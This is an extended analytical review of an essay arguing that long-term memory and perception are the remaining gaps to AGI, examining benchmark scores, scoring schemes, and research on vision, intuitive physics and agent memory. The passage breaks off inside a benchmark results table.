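# "AGI's Last Bottlenecks": long-term memory and perception as the remaining gaps to AGI

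## The essay's argument and the scores it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI with the full range of human mental abilities. In the autumn of 2025, prominent people in the field expected AGI, or something like it, anywhere from the end of 2026 to about a decade later. Their estimates differed partly because they meant different things by the term. To make the dispute more manageable, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) took a precise definition of AGI, looked at where existing models fell short of it, and asked how hard each shortfall would be to fix. The online magazine AI Frontiers published their essay, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, on 22 October 2025.

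The definition comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), a research paper from the same month. Adam Khoja, one of the paper's 33 authors, wrote the essay with Laura Hiscott, a core contributor at AI Frontiers who is not an author of the paper. Dan Hendrycks, the paper's lead author, gave substantial input while they drafted it. The essay carries a note that the opinions are Khoja's own and may differ from those of the paper's other authors. It is therefore an interpretation by people close to the definition, not an independent check on the scores.

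Reduced to its premises, the argument runs:

1. AGI means matching or exceeding a well-educated adult across ten broad mental abilities.
2. To judge how far away it is, look at where models lose points and set aside the areas where they already excel.
3. Outside long-term memory storage, most of the losses come from perception (taking in images, video and sound), and ordinary incremental research will close them.
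4. Long-term memory storage, the capacity to go on learning from experience after training, needs one breakthrough, about as large as the one behind the first "reasoning" models of 2024, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.
5. AGI is therefore probably years away and not decades.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues call an AI an AGI if it can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They turned this definition into tests using Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which comes from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities. Psychologists built the theory with factor analysis, a statistical method that analyzes many people's scores to find groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. A century of this work produced a hierarchy with dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom,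 such as holding a string of digits in mind. These group into broad abilities such as reasoning or visual processing. A single general factor, *g*, is at the top, because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do better than average on the others too. Almost all major clinical intelligence tests now follow the CHC scheme, openly or implicitly.

The definition adapts ten broad abilities from this tradition and gives each 10 points. The total is the AGI Score, and a score of 100% counts as AGI. Each ability's points are divided among narrow tasks, usually worth one or two points each. For example, an AI earns the two points for social science by getting the top grade in any two of five Advanced Placement exams, which American secondary-school students take for university credit. The definition excludes motor skills and touch. The paper specifies tasks but doesn't fix a dataset for each,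 so people grade a system by hand with the best tests available, and two graders may reach different totals.

Hendrycks and colleagues scored two of OpenAI's language models this way.

| Ability (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Lost by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | Decoding, comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 | 0 |
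| Mathematics | Arithmetic through calculus | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, reading other minds | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | Holding and manipulating information within a task | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information across sessions | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without making things up | 4 | 4 | 6 |
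| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images and video | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** | **43** |

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for their AGI definition still listed scores for only these two models, the newer of which OpenAI released in August 2025. Any claim about how later models would score therefore has to be based on other tests.

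### Where the 43 points went

Memory storage is the largest single loss. The sub-scores make it possible to add up the perception losses recorded under other names, and that total is larger.

Working memory is the clearest case. GPT-5 got both points for text but lost both for sound, three of the four for images and video, and one of the two for matching items across senses. These six auditory, visual and cross-modal points, plus the ten lost in visual and auditory processing, add up to 16.

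Gaps in visual ability may also explain points lost elsewhere, though this is less certain. Induction (working out a rule from examples) is worth four points, split evenly between puzzles described in words and puzzles drawn as pictures. GPT-5 got two. Khoja and Hiscott report that models do far better on the worded versions, so the missing two are very probably the visual ones. GPT-5 also passed only four of six tests of retrieval fluency. Hendrycks and colleagues do not state which two it failed, but two of the six, naming objects in a slideshow and sketching as many figures as possible, require sight or drawing. GPT-4, which could not see at all, also scored four, which suggests that GPT-5 failed those two.

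The remaining score is for speed, where GPT-5 earned three points for reading, writing and arithmetic and none for the other seven tasks, which include visual search, reacting to a colour and moving a mouse pointer. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this partly to slow processing of images and sound. Perception can't explain all seven failures, though, because one sample item only requires picking the larger of two written numbers. They also note that GPT-5 often takes a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode.

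On a generous count, perception accounts for at most 27 of the 43 points GPT-5 lost, and memory storage accounts for 10. This grouping is inferred from the sub-scores and appears in neither the paper nor the essay, but it supports the first half of premise 3. If speed losses are excluded, perception still accounts for about 20 of the 33 points lost outside memory storage. If only vision, hearing and working memory count, it accounts for 16, just under half. Six points fit neither heading: four for hallucination (stating false things with confidence), one for a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning, and one for culture, which is tested partly with pictures and music, though the paper does not record which questions GPT-5 got wrong.

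The gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 support the essay less than the total suggests. GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, but none of the gain was in storage, retrieval or speed, which account for 23 of the 43 points still missing. Ten of the 30 points came in vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero because it could not take in images or sound. The scores are therefore little reason to project a straight line from 27 through 57 to 100. In the essay's defence, most tasks are pass or fail, so a model can get much faster or more accurate without passing more of them. Khoja and Hiscott observe that speed and cost at a given level of performance have improved dramatically every year, but the table does not show these improvements.

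### Whether a map of human abilities fits machines

CHC theory describes how people differ, and AI models may not differ along the same lines. Several researchers have applied the same kind of statistics to language models, treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) as the tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that a single component accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, compared with typically 40 to 60% for people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), also found a strong general factor. Below that factor, reading and writing combined with specialist knowledge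 into a single ability, which the AGI definition scores as two.

On this evidence, models look more uniform than people, even though GPT-5's scores range from 0 to 10. The most likely reason is the choice of benchmarks. Krakauer's five cover general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, and leave out almost everything on which GPT-5 scored badly. Models are also successive products, each built to beat the last, so later ones do better at everything at once. Krakauer warns that this inflates the correlations. In his data, the general component fell to 64% on a four-benchmark set once reasoning models arrived, though that figure comes from only four models. The factor studies give some reason to doubt that the boundaries between human abilities apply to models, but they provide almost no evidence about memory storage or vision.

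For premise 1 this may not matter much. If AGI means matching an educated adult, then a list of what educated adults can do is the right list, regardless of how machine abilities cluster. The more serious worry is whether a given test measures the same thing in a person and in a model, which psychometricians call measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that nobody can treat a model's score on a human test as equivalent to a person's without checking for this first. Top marks in a psychology exam show, among other things, that a person can learn a subject from a textbook in a year, but they don't show this about a model trained on much of the internet. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies the point to psychometric definitions of AGI, arguing that a standard procedure makes the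 testing repeatable but does not establish that it measures the named ability in a machine. It also distinguishes CHC theory, which has independent origins, from the later decisions about which tests to adapt and how to weight them. The century of evidence behind the theory does not cover those decisions.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that although reasoning tests predict how well people do on other mental tasks, that correlation "does not necessarily hold for AI systems". They also advise graders to rephrase questions so that a model cannot pass on memorised answers, but this does not settle whether a model's score predicts how well it does on other tasks.

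The October 2025 LessWrong forum post *a bad definition of agi* raises the opposite objection, that a genuine AGI could fail the test. Its example is a system of four parts, none very intelligent alone, that together think as well as a person. Such a system might lose points on the memory-storage tests because their rules disable external tools. The post also questions why looking something up in a database counts as a workaround when a model may write out a chain of reasoning before answering, which uses skill with language to make up for weak logic. This second objection seems fair, since the paper has no clear rule for telling the two apart. The four-part example is weaker, since Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly allow for a separate memory module that adjusts the model's own parameters.

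Google DeepMind has since produced a different list. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) also list ten items, which they call faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning and inhibition, problem solving, and social cognition. Mathematics and reading are not separate faculties, and world knowledge falls under memory. Speed is also left out because it depends partly on hardware and networks, though Burnell and colleagues would measure it alongside the faculties. GPT-5 lost seven of its 43 missing points on speed, and those would not count in this profile. Metacognition and attention are separate faculties here, whereas a weakness in either would lose a model few points under the definition the essay uses.

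The DeepMind protocol is also stricter. It requires private test questions, outside auditors, and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education who take the same tests. The resulting profile shows the share of those adults the system beats on each faculty, with no overall score. Burnell and colleagues criticize existing efforts, including the Hendrycks definition, for not covering the full breadth of human cognition and for lacking robust comparisons with people. They acknowledge that some aspects of human cognition will probably not matter for machines, and that good tests barely exist for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They scored no real system, and the profiles in their paper are hypothetical. They agree with the Hendrycks group on the essay's central complaint, noting that many current systems learn only during training or within a single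 context and arguing that a robust AI should learn and retain new things over time.

### Equal weights and a single sum

The argument for equal weights rests mostly on not knowing which abilities matter most in a machine. Hendrycks and colleagues gave each ability 10 points to stay agnostic on that question and to favour breadth, and they accept that other schemes could be reasonable. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) replies that equal weighting is itself a strong claim. He argues that a slow system can still learn and reason, whereas one that retains nothing cannot build on experience. He proposes weights that draw on human data, chiefly on how closely each ability tracks *g*, and offers an illustrative set: 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 12% each for working memory and for reading and writing, 8% each for vision and hearing, 7% each for memory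 storage and retrieval, and 6% for speed.

Those weights have an odd effect on the example that motivated them, raising GPT-5's published score from 57% to about 64% and cutting the penalty for having no memory storage from 10 points to 7. Working memory then becomes the largest loss by a small margin. Human correlations are a poor guide to the importance of an ability that every healthy person has and current models lack. Reynolds calls his numbers provisional and would revise them once experiments show how improving or degrading one ability affects an AI. Until then, equal weights look no worse than his, and the table's two main results, no points for memory storage and a large loss in perception, hold under either scheme.

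Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the adding itself. A sum lets brilliance in one place pay for total failure in another. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages that a number *p* controls:

M(*p*) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/*p*)

Each s is the score on one ability. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores reduce the result more. At *p* = 0 it gives the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores), and at *p* = −1 the harmonic mean. Fourati averages the results over *p* from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. The 58% is one point above the paper's present total for GPT-5.

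The direction of the result is sound, but the exact numbers are not very reliable. The geometric mean is zero if any of the ten scores is zero, so Fourati replaces zero with one millionth. The 16% he reports for GPT-5 at *p* = 0 depends on that choice. Replacing zero with one hundredth instead gives about 39%.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated the objection and warned that the total "could be misleading." They write that a system could score 90% overall but zero on memory storage, and would then have a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They compare the mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, and recommend publishing the full profile alongside the total.

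Premise 2 holds up fairly well here, because finding where models lose points means reading the profile of scores. The forecast at the end of the essay is also safer than it first looks, because it concerns a score above 95%. A model with full marks on everything else would still need at least six of the ten points for memory storage to get there, so a model that scored 90% with no memory storage would not qualify. The subtitle's claim that AI is "already halfway to AGI" is more vulnerable, because it treats points as units of distance, and nothing in the scoring makes the ten points for memory storage as easy to gain as the ten for mathematics.

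## Weak perception: what models fail to see and hear, and whether it explains their reasoning errors

Perception covers several abilities that were at very different stages in 2025, though Premise 3 treats it as a single problem for ordinary research to solve. Khoja and Hiscott compare the vision of earlier models to that of a person who glimpses a picture for a fraction of a second, long enough to name the objects in it but not to count them or mentally rotate a shape. Newer models did better but still fell short on visual reasoning, memory for places, and intuitive physics (the everyday sense of how objects behave).

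The AGI definition includes a test with a pass mark for each of these three abilities. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, is the baseline for all three.

| Ability | Test | GPT-4o | Best score reported in 2025 | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning, such as mental folding | SPACE | 43.8% | 70.8% (GPT-5) | 80% |
| Keeping track of location in a space | MindCube | 38.8% | 59.7% (GPT-5) | 90% |
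| Judging whether a video is physically possible | IntPhys 2 | 53.8% | 57.5% (V-JEPA 2) | 85% |

People average 88.9% on the part of SPACE that Khoja and Hiscott used. Guessing would score 50% on IntPhys 2, so models had made almost no progress on that test, though they had made real progress on the first two.

### How the marking hides gradual progress

GPT-5's improvement on SPACE did not raise its AGI Score. Hendrycks and colleagues give the two points for visual reasoning only to a model that is proficient in every skill they list, which means scoring above 80% on SPACE and four other tests: SpatialViz-Bench (rotating and folding shapes), CharXiv (reading charts), ERQA (reasoning about physical tasks, such as which path a zip should follow) and ClockBench (reading clock hands). A model could improve on all five tests without gaining a point, then gain both when its last score below the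 threshold rises from 79% to 81%.

Basic perception is scored in a similar way. It covers five tasks: recognising objects, captioning images, captioning short clips, and spotting anomalies in images and in videos. A model proficient in one of them gets two points, and only a model proficient in all five gets four. GPT-5 got two. The pass marks for recognising objects are 85% on ImageNet's photographs and 90% on the harder ImageNet-R. Spotting anomalies in videos requires more than 85% on IntPhys 2, so a model near chance on that test can't get four points, however well it recognises objects.

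The underlying scores are therefore a better guide to progress than the points. GPT-5 came out 15 months after GPT-4o and scored 27 percentage points higher on SPACE, a gain of 1.8 a month. On MindCube the gain was 20.9 percentage points, or 1.4 a month. If those rates held, models would pass 80% on SPACE around January 2026 and reach 90% on MindCube around the middle of 2027. A model would still need more than 80% on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial memory from video, to earn the single point for navigation.

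These dates are projections from 2025 scores, and two scores are too few to show whether the rate of progress is constant. Khoja and Hiscott also give no scores for VSI-Bench, ERQA or ClockBench. Their case for steady progress is reasonable for visual reasoning, where GPT-5 was nine points short on SPACE, but weaker for spatial memory, where it was 30 points short on MindCube.

### Hearing

GPT-5 got all four points for transcribing speech, which required error rates no worse than a person's on both clean and noisy recordings, and two of the three for its own voice. It got none for the other hearing abilities: rhythm, musical judgment and phonetic coding, which includes tasks such as saying "glint" without the "l".

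Khoja and Hiscott think these gaps remain because large AI companies give audio a low priority, not because researchers don't know how to close them. Their evidence is Sesame AI, a startup that makes voice companions. They write that in October 2025, its voice models from the previous winter still far outperformed those of the leading companies. If a startup can do this with known techniques, better-labelled recordings and shorter delays should be enough for the rest of the industry to close the gaps.

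The comparison is a good argument about voice, but voice accounts for only one of the four missing points. A companion's natural-sounding speech is little evidence that the model can tell which of two notes is higher or keep a beat. Expressive speech might also help with one of the two points for auditory working memory, which involves repeating a sentence with an added sigh or in a deeper voice. For rhythm, music and phonetics, the essay makes only the general observation that models have tended to learn audio more easily than vision.

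### Whether poor eyesight explains poor reasoning

Khoja and Hiscott argue that weak perception, rather than weak reasoning, is probably what keeps models from full marks on reasoning. Their first piece of evidence is Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which the test-taker works out the rule behind a grid of shapes and picks the missing one. Top models score 15 to 40 points higher when they receive a written description of the problem instead of the image, and with the description they beat most people. The second comes from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles by the researcher François Chollet in which a few examples show how one coloured grid turns into another. When an engineer enlarged the grids without changing their logic, the models' performance dropped sharply.

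A gap of 15 to 40 points is hard to explain without perception. But some of it may come from reasoning that the writer of the written description did for the model. The writer has already decided that the number of shapes and their shading matter, and noticing this is part of what makes the original task hard.

The enlarged puzzles are weaker evidence of poor perception than they look. Testers usually give ARC-AGI puzzles to language models as rows of numbers, one for each cell, rather than as pictures. Doubling a grid's height and width therefore produces four times as many numbers. A model that then fails has trouble with long input, which is arguably closer to a working memory problem than a visual one. Khoja and Hiscott partly concede this when they describe the enlarged puzzle as a much longer problem for the model.

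*Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models* (2025) tests the claim more directly, though on questions about physical scenes rather than abstract puzzles. It splits benchmark questions into subtests of perception (objects, colours, what hides what) and physical reasoning (where things will move), and applies them to six leading vision models. Identifying the right objects was only weakly linked to answering correctly, whereas the link should be strong if perception were the main obstacle. Models often answered correctly without detecting the relevant objects, and they also failed questions after getting both the perception and the physics right. Their errors therefore came at least partly from difficulty combining the two.

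Results since the essay support one half of its claim, that abstract reasoning is not the obstacle. Khoja and Hiscott wrote that models remained below human level on ARC-AGI. On the original puzzles, two human testers scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and at least two untrained people solved each puzzle in the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second, according to the results list kept by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best score on ARC-AGI-2 in the foundation's competition, which requires open-source systems that run offline, rose from 24% to 91% in a year. But these scores are weak evidence of how well models see, because models usually receive the puzzles as numbers.

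### Games without instructions

The third version is a harder test for the essay's diagnosis. The foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) as a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, guess the goal, work out the rules and plan. The games use no language and assume no outside knowledge, and people can solve all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues connect this challenge to the card-sorting test that GPT-5 failed.

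Leading models did extremely badly at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May 2026, reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays. AI coding agents compared each model's reasoning with a known winning strategy, and people checked the findings. For GPT-5.5, ARC Prize had to use a separate run that drew out more explanation than the scored one.

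In the most common failure, models perceived what an action did but did not turn it into a rule for the whole game. In the game cd82, for example, the player must turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. Opus 4.7 had identified the action that turned the bucket by its fourth move and the one that dipped it by its sixth, but it never combined the two. Models also cleared a level by luck and carried the wrong theory into the next. In another game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, and the model never recovered from its mistake.

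A third pattern does relate to perception. Models mistook the unfamiliar games for superficially similar ones they knew from training, such as Tetris or Breakout, and then wasted moves playing by the wrong rules. Even here, the models had registered what was on the screen but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

Other results suggest that reading the screen was not the main difficulty. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on the games. Tufa Labs won the first stage of the 2026 competition, which ended in late June, with a small open-source model that ARC Prize describes as treating each game like a coding problem. The system converts the state of the game into Python, so it has no picture to interpret. The team also won the final in December, scoring 72.6%.

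Part of the failure was forgetting. In the official test setup, as The Decoder reported, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every move and scored 7.8%. OpenAI then ran the same model with two settings changed, so that it kept its reasoning between moves and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. The score tripled, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With these settings the model solved all six levels of cd82, the bucket game, in which no leading model had got past the first level under official conditions. ARC Prize replied that it leaves company-specific settings out of its official scores to keep the comparison between models fair. That is a good reason for the rule, but it means that the early scores reflected the loss of earlier reasoning as well as the model's ability to understand a new game.

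The models themselves also improved. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7% in a standard setup, where it could carry forward notes it chose, and 99.9% in a setup that preserved its reasoning. Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In the standard setup, the score rose from GPT-5.6's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% in under two months. The often-repeated comparison of 7.8% with 99.9% mixes the two setups, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. TNW also notes that Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to none when the setup preserved its earlier work, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard setup.

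By late November the best results were 100% for OpenAI, 99.1% for Google and 97.7% for Anthropic. Faisal reports that OpenAI's figure again depended on the company's own setup. The essay's diagnosis was less accurate than its forecast. Memory within a task explains a good deal of why models failed these games, but perception explains little. The models also went from failing almost completely to hardly failing at all in about half a year.

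### World models and the physical world

ARC Prize attributes much of Astra's success to the way it turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and tracked changes in its own shorthand. These rules are a world model in the sense of an internal account of how an environment behaves, which lets a system predict what an action will do. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, means something more demanding by the term. He argues that language models lack a grasp of the physical world and that acquiring one may take a more fundamental advance. Success at finding rules for a puzzle game on a small grid doesn't resolve his objection, because physical events, such as a cup falling, don't arrive already described in symbols.

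*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is closer to what he means. It contains 1,416 short animated videos built around four principles that infants grasp early: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and do not pass through each other. The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick in the way. Rolling straight on is possible only when the path is clear, and swerving is possible only when the brick is there. Each movement appears once as possible and once as impossible, so a model can't succeed by learning which movements look odd.

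People scored 96.4%, while the best model of any kind scored 57.5% and the best language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55.6%. Bordes and colleagues report each model's best run, often out of about a dozen, which favors the models, and the majority verdict of three people, which favors the people. Neither choice comes close to explaining the 39-point gap.

The best model, V-JEPA 2, belongs to a family built on an approach that LeCun advocates. These models predict what comes next in a video as an abstract summary of the scene instead of pixel by pixel. On an older, simpler version of the test, the first V-JEPA scored 98.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 56.4%. On the new version, with realistic scenes and moving cameras, the first V-JEPA fell to 53.8% and V-JEPA 2 was only two points ahead of Gemini. The results suggest that general-purpose language models were missing something, and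 that LeCun's approach had not yet supplied it. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), an opinion paper that uses the same test, argues that video alone may not be enough for any model.

Khoja and Hiscott reply that general progress in AI improves many capabilities at once, so large gains on IntPhys 2 from ordinary engineering would not surprise them. This argument is weaker than their argument about visual reasoning, where they could point to a 27-point rise. On IntPhys 2, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, released about a year apart, differ by two points.

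In later tests of physical understanding, models score well above chance on some questions and are unreliable on others. In *PhysicsMind* (2026), GPT-5 answered 70% of questions about balance and levers correctly, while the weakest models scored no better than the 25% expected from guessing. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for numerical answers about more than 3,300 combinations of video and text, and found that they relied more on memorised facts than on the video. This counts against the idea that better vision would be enough to fix these errors, because a model that answers from memory may not use what it sees.

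The most recent evidence, from *RoboProbe* (November 2026), concerns two of the same principles as IntPhys 2. The paper measures how well Google's Gemini picks out physically implausible robot videos, most of them made by AI. It uses average precision, which is high when a model ranks the faulty videos above the sound ones. Guessing would score about the same as the share of faulty videos. Gemini scored 0.71 for objects that wrongly vanish or appear, where guessing would give 0.20, and 0.38 for solid objects that pass through each other, where guessing would give 0.17. A method built for the task did better on both, at 0.86 and 0.58.

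Gemini was therefore performing well above chance by late 2026, which gives some support to the rising tide. But these conditions are easier than the matched sets of IntPhys 2, where a physically impossible video differs from a possible one only in whether an obstacle is present, and a score of 0.38 on solidity is far below people's near-perfect judgment. Of all the gaps that Khoja and Hiscott assign to business-as-usual research, intuitive physics has the least evidence to support that assignment.

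## Missing long-term memory: what counts as storing experience, and what has been built

Long-term memory storage is the one gap that Khoja and Hiscott do not expect ordinary research to close. It results from how companies train and run language models. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and the developer then freezes them. Anything new that a user tells the model goes only into the context window, the text and other input it can attend to at one time. The contents of the window disappear when the session closes, and the next session starts from the same weights. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which patients keep their old memories but cannot form new ones.

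Developers freeze the weights for practical reasons. Retraining from scratch with new data added works, but it is too expensive to do often. Smaller updates are cheaper, but they tend to damage what the model has already learned.

### What the ten points test

Hendrycks and colleagues divide the ten points for memory storage among nine tests.

| Type of memory | Test | Points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
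| Associative | Links between text, sound and images | 2 | Put a name to a voice or face |
| Associative | Personal preferences | 1 | Keep using the Oxford comma without a reminder |
| Associative | Procedures | 1 | Encrypt a message with a cipher taught earlier |
| Meaningful | Stories | 1 | Explain the plot of a 3,000-word story |
| Meaningful | Films | 1 | Explain a character's motives |
| Meaningful | Events | 1 | Say which of two topics came up first |
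| Verbatim | Short sequences | 1 | Repeat a phone number or a limerick |
| Verbatim | Sets | 1 | List 10 to 20 words with at least 90% accuracy |
| Verbatim | Designs | 1 | Redraw a circuit diagram |

The tester must ask the questions in a new session, so that the system can't answer from its context window, and must disable external tools such as internet search. Most examples use a delay of 48 hours' worth of experience, and some use a week's worth. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on all nine.

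Eight of the ten points are for recalling something. The other two, for preferences and procedures, require the system to apply what someone taught it. For instance, if a user mentions a new weight and asks for their body mass index a week later, the system should use the new weight. None of the tests measures whether a system gets better at a job by doing it, so one that remembered every instruction but kept making the same mistakes could get full marks.

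A system could therefore earn all ten points by combining recall with models' existing ability to follow instructions. Khoja and Hiscott equate memory storage with continual learning, which they describe as learning from new experiences and adapting behaviour over the long term. The essay is wrong to equate the two, because the tests cover remembering but very little adapting. A text-only memory might even be enough for the essay's forecast, which requires at least six points. Five of the tests need only text and a sixth uses both words and images, so such a memory could earn up to six points.

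### Long contexts and written notes

The simplest substitute for memory is to keep the whole record of earlier work in the context window. The model reads that record each time it answers and can pick up facts and patterns from it without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this approach is inefficient and expensive, can overload the model's attention, and breaks down on tasks that build up days or weeks of context. When the window is full, the software has to drop old material or replace it with a summary, a step called compaction.

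New material can also displace old material. Behrouz and colleagues gave models texts in two languages absent from their training, Manchu and Kalamang, and had them translate into English. Models given one language in context learned to translate it to some extent, but when they were given both in sequence, their performance fell most of the way back to where it had started.

Written notes avoid the limit on length. As the model works, it saves short files outside the context window. In a later session, software searches the files or loads a summary of them, and puts the result into the window. This helps only if the model writes down the right things, keeps them up to date and finds them again. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes the difficulty of deciding what is worth remembering before the model knows what comes next.

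In one of the company's experiments, Claude models kept notes while playing the video game Pokémon Red. Sonnet 3.7 recorded every battle, item and character, as 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*. After 10,000 steps it had 413 files and one of the badges that mark progress in the game. The newer Fable 5 kept nine files of plans and tested rules, and won four badges. Fable 5 is also a much stronger model, so its better notes may explain only part of the difference. A separate incident is more direct evidence that notes can do harm. Claude wrote down the wrong location for a building, trusted the note, and went in circles until a review of the game logs corrected it.

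Anthropic calls this kind of review "dreaming". Between sessions, a model rereads its logs, corrects its notes and reorganises them, sometimes into linked pages like a wiki. According to *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, Opus 5 met 61% of the marking criteria on questions about company documents with a wiki and a search tool, and 53% with search alone. The test had only 25 questions, and the wiki did not clearly help on another task, where finding a single document was usually enough.

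Good notes are also useless if the software doesn't find them. Lorica's *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (2026) gives an example from Continual-ARC, a benchmark in which puzzles recur. One system had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle, but it chose six memory entries before seeing which puzzle came next. It retrieved the right rule on only 40 of the 154 occasions when the rule was available. Choosing the entries after seeing the puzzle would be an obvious improvement, so this is more a design mistake than a limit of notes.

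### Whether a workaround is memory

Hendrycks and colleagues call long context windows and database search "capability contortions", meaning that a system uses a strong ability to cover for a missing one. A long context window makes up for missing long-term storage. They argue that database search hides the lack of a persistent store for private interactions and can't replace the integrated memory that real learning requires. They worry that people who mistake these workarounds for real abilities will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

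One reply is that a workaround counts as memory if it performs well enough. The definition of AGI concerns what a system can do, and its test scores depend on its answers. If an assistant with a folder of notes remembers a client's preferences after a year as reliably as a human colleague would, it is hard to say what it lacks. This seems right, but it doesn't show that any workaround performs that well. The complaint about contortions is most useful as a testable prediction that long contexts and notes will fail, or cost too much, as experience accumulates.

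The reply is also relevant to scoring commercial products. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, memories are files that developers can export, edit and share among agents. A strict grader might treat these files as an external tool and disable them, because they are separate from the model. But the test rules give internet search as the example of a forbidden tool, and search brings in information that the system never encountered. A store that the system fills from its own sessions looks much more like the persistent store that Hendrycks and colleagues find missing.

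The most sensible reading would count a built-in memory that the system writes and searches without human help, but not databases that people prepared. Existing products would then probably earn several of the ten points, since repeating a phone number from a file is easy. This would shrink the largest gap in GPT-5's profile even though no system had become better at learning from experience.

### Measuring whether experience helps

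*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests for improvement directly. Released in June 2026, it has 301 problems in six domains: software engineering, radio-signal monitoring, disease studies, database queries, poker and sales forecasting. The problems in each domain share a hidden structure that a system can discover only by working through them. In the database task, for example, a system answers 40 questions about product reviews stored under obscure labels, with some prices in cents and others in dollars. It scores higher if it uses fewer queries, so learning the labels early helps with later questions. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

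A strong model could do well on these problems without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice, once with its earlier experience and once with a fresh start on every problem, and compare the average rewards:

Gain = (reward with experience − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

If a system averages 0.4 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 25%, because it improved by 0.15 out of a possible 0.6.

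The paper's main finding is that keeping the full history in context outperformed dedicated memory systems. The table compares the paper's results with the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page as of late November 2026. "Notepad" means the model keeps its own notes. Mem0 extracts and retrieves memories automatically, and ACE maintains a playbook and updates it after each problem.

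| Model | Memory method | Gain in the paper | Gain on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% | 24.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | 6.2% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4% | 8.1% |

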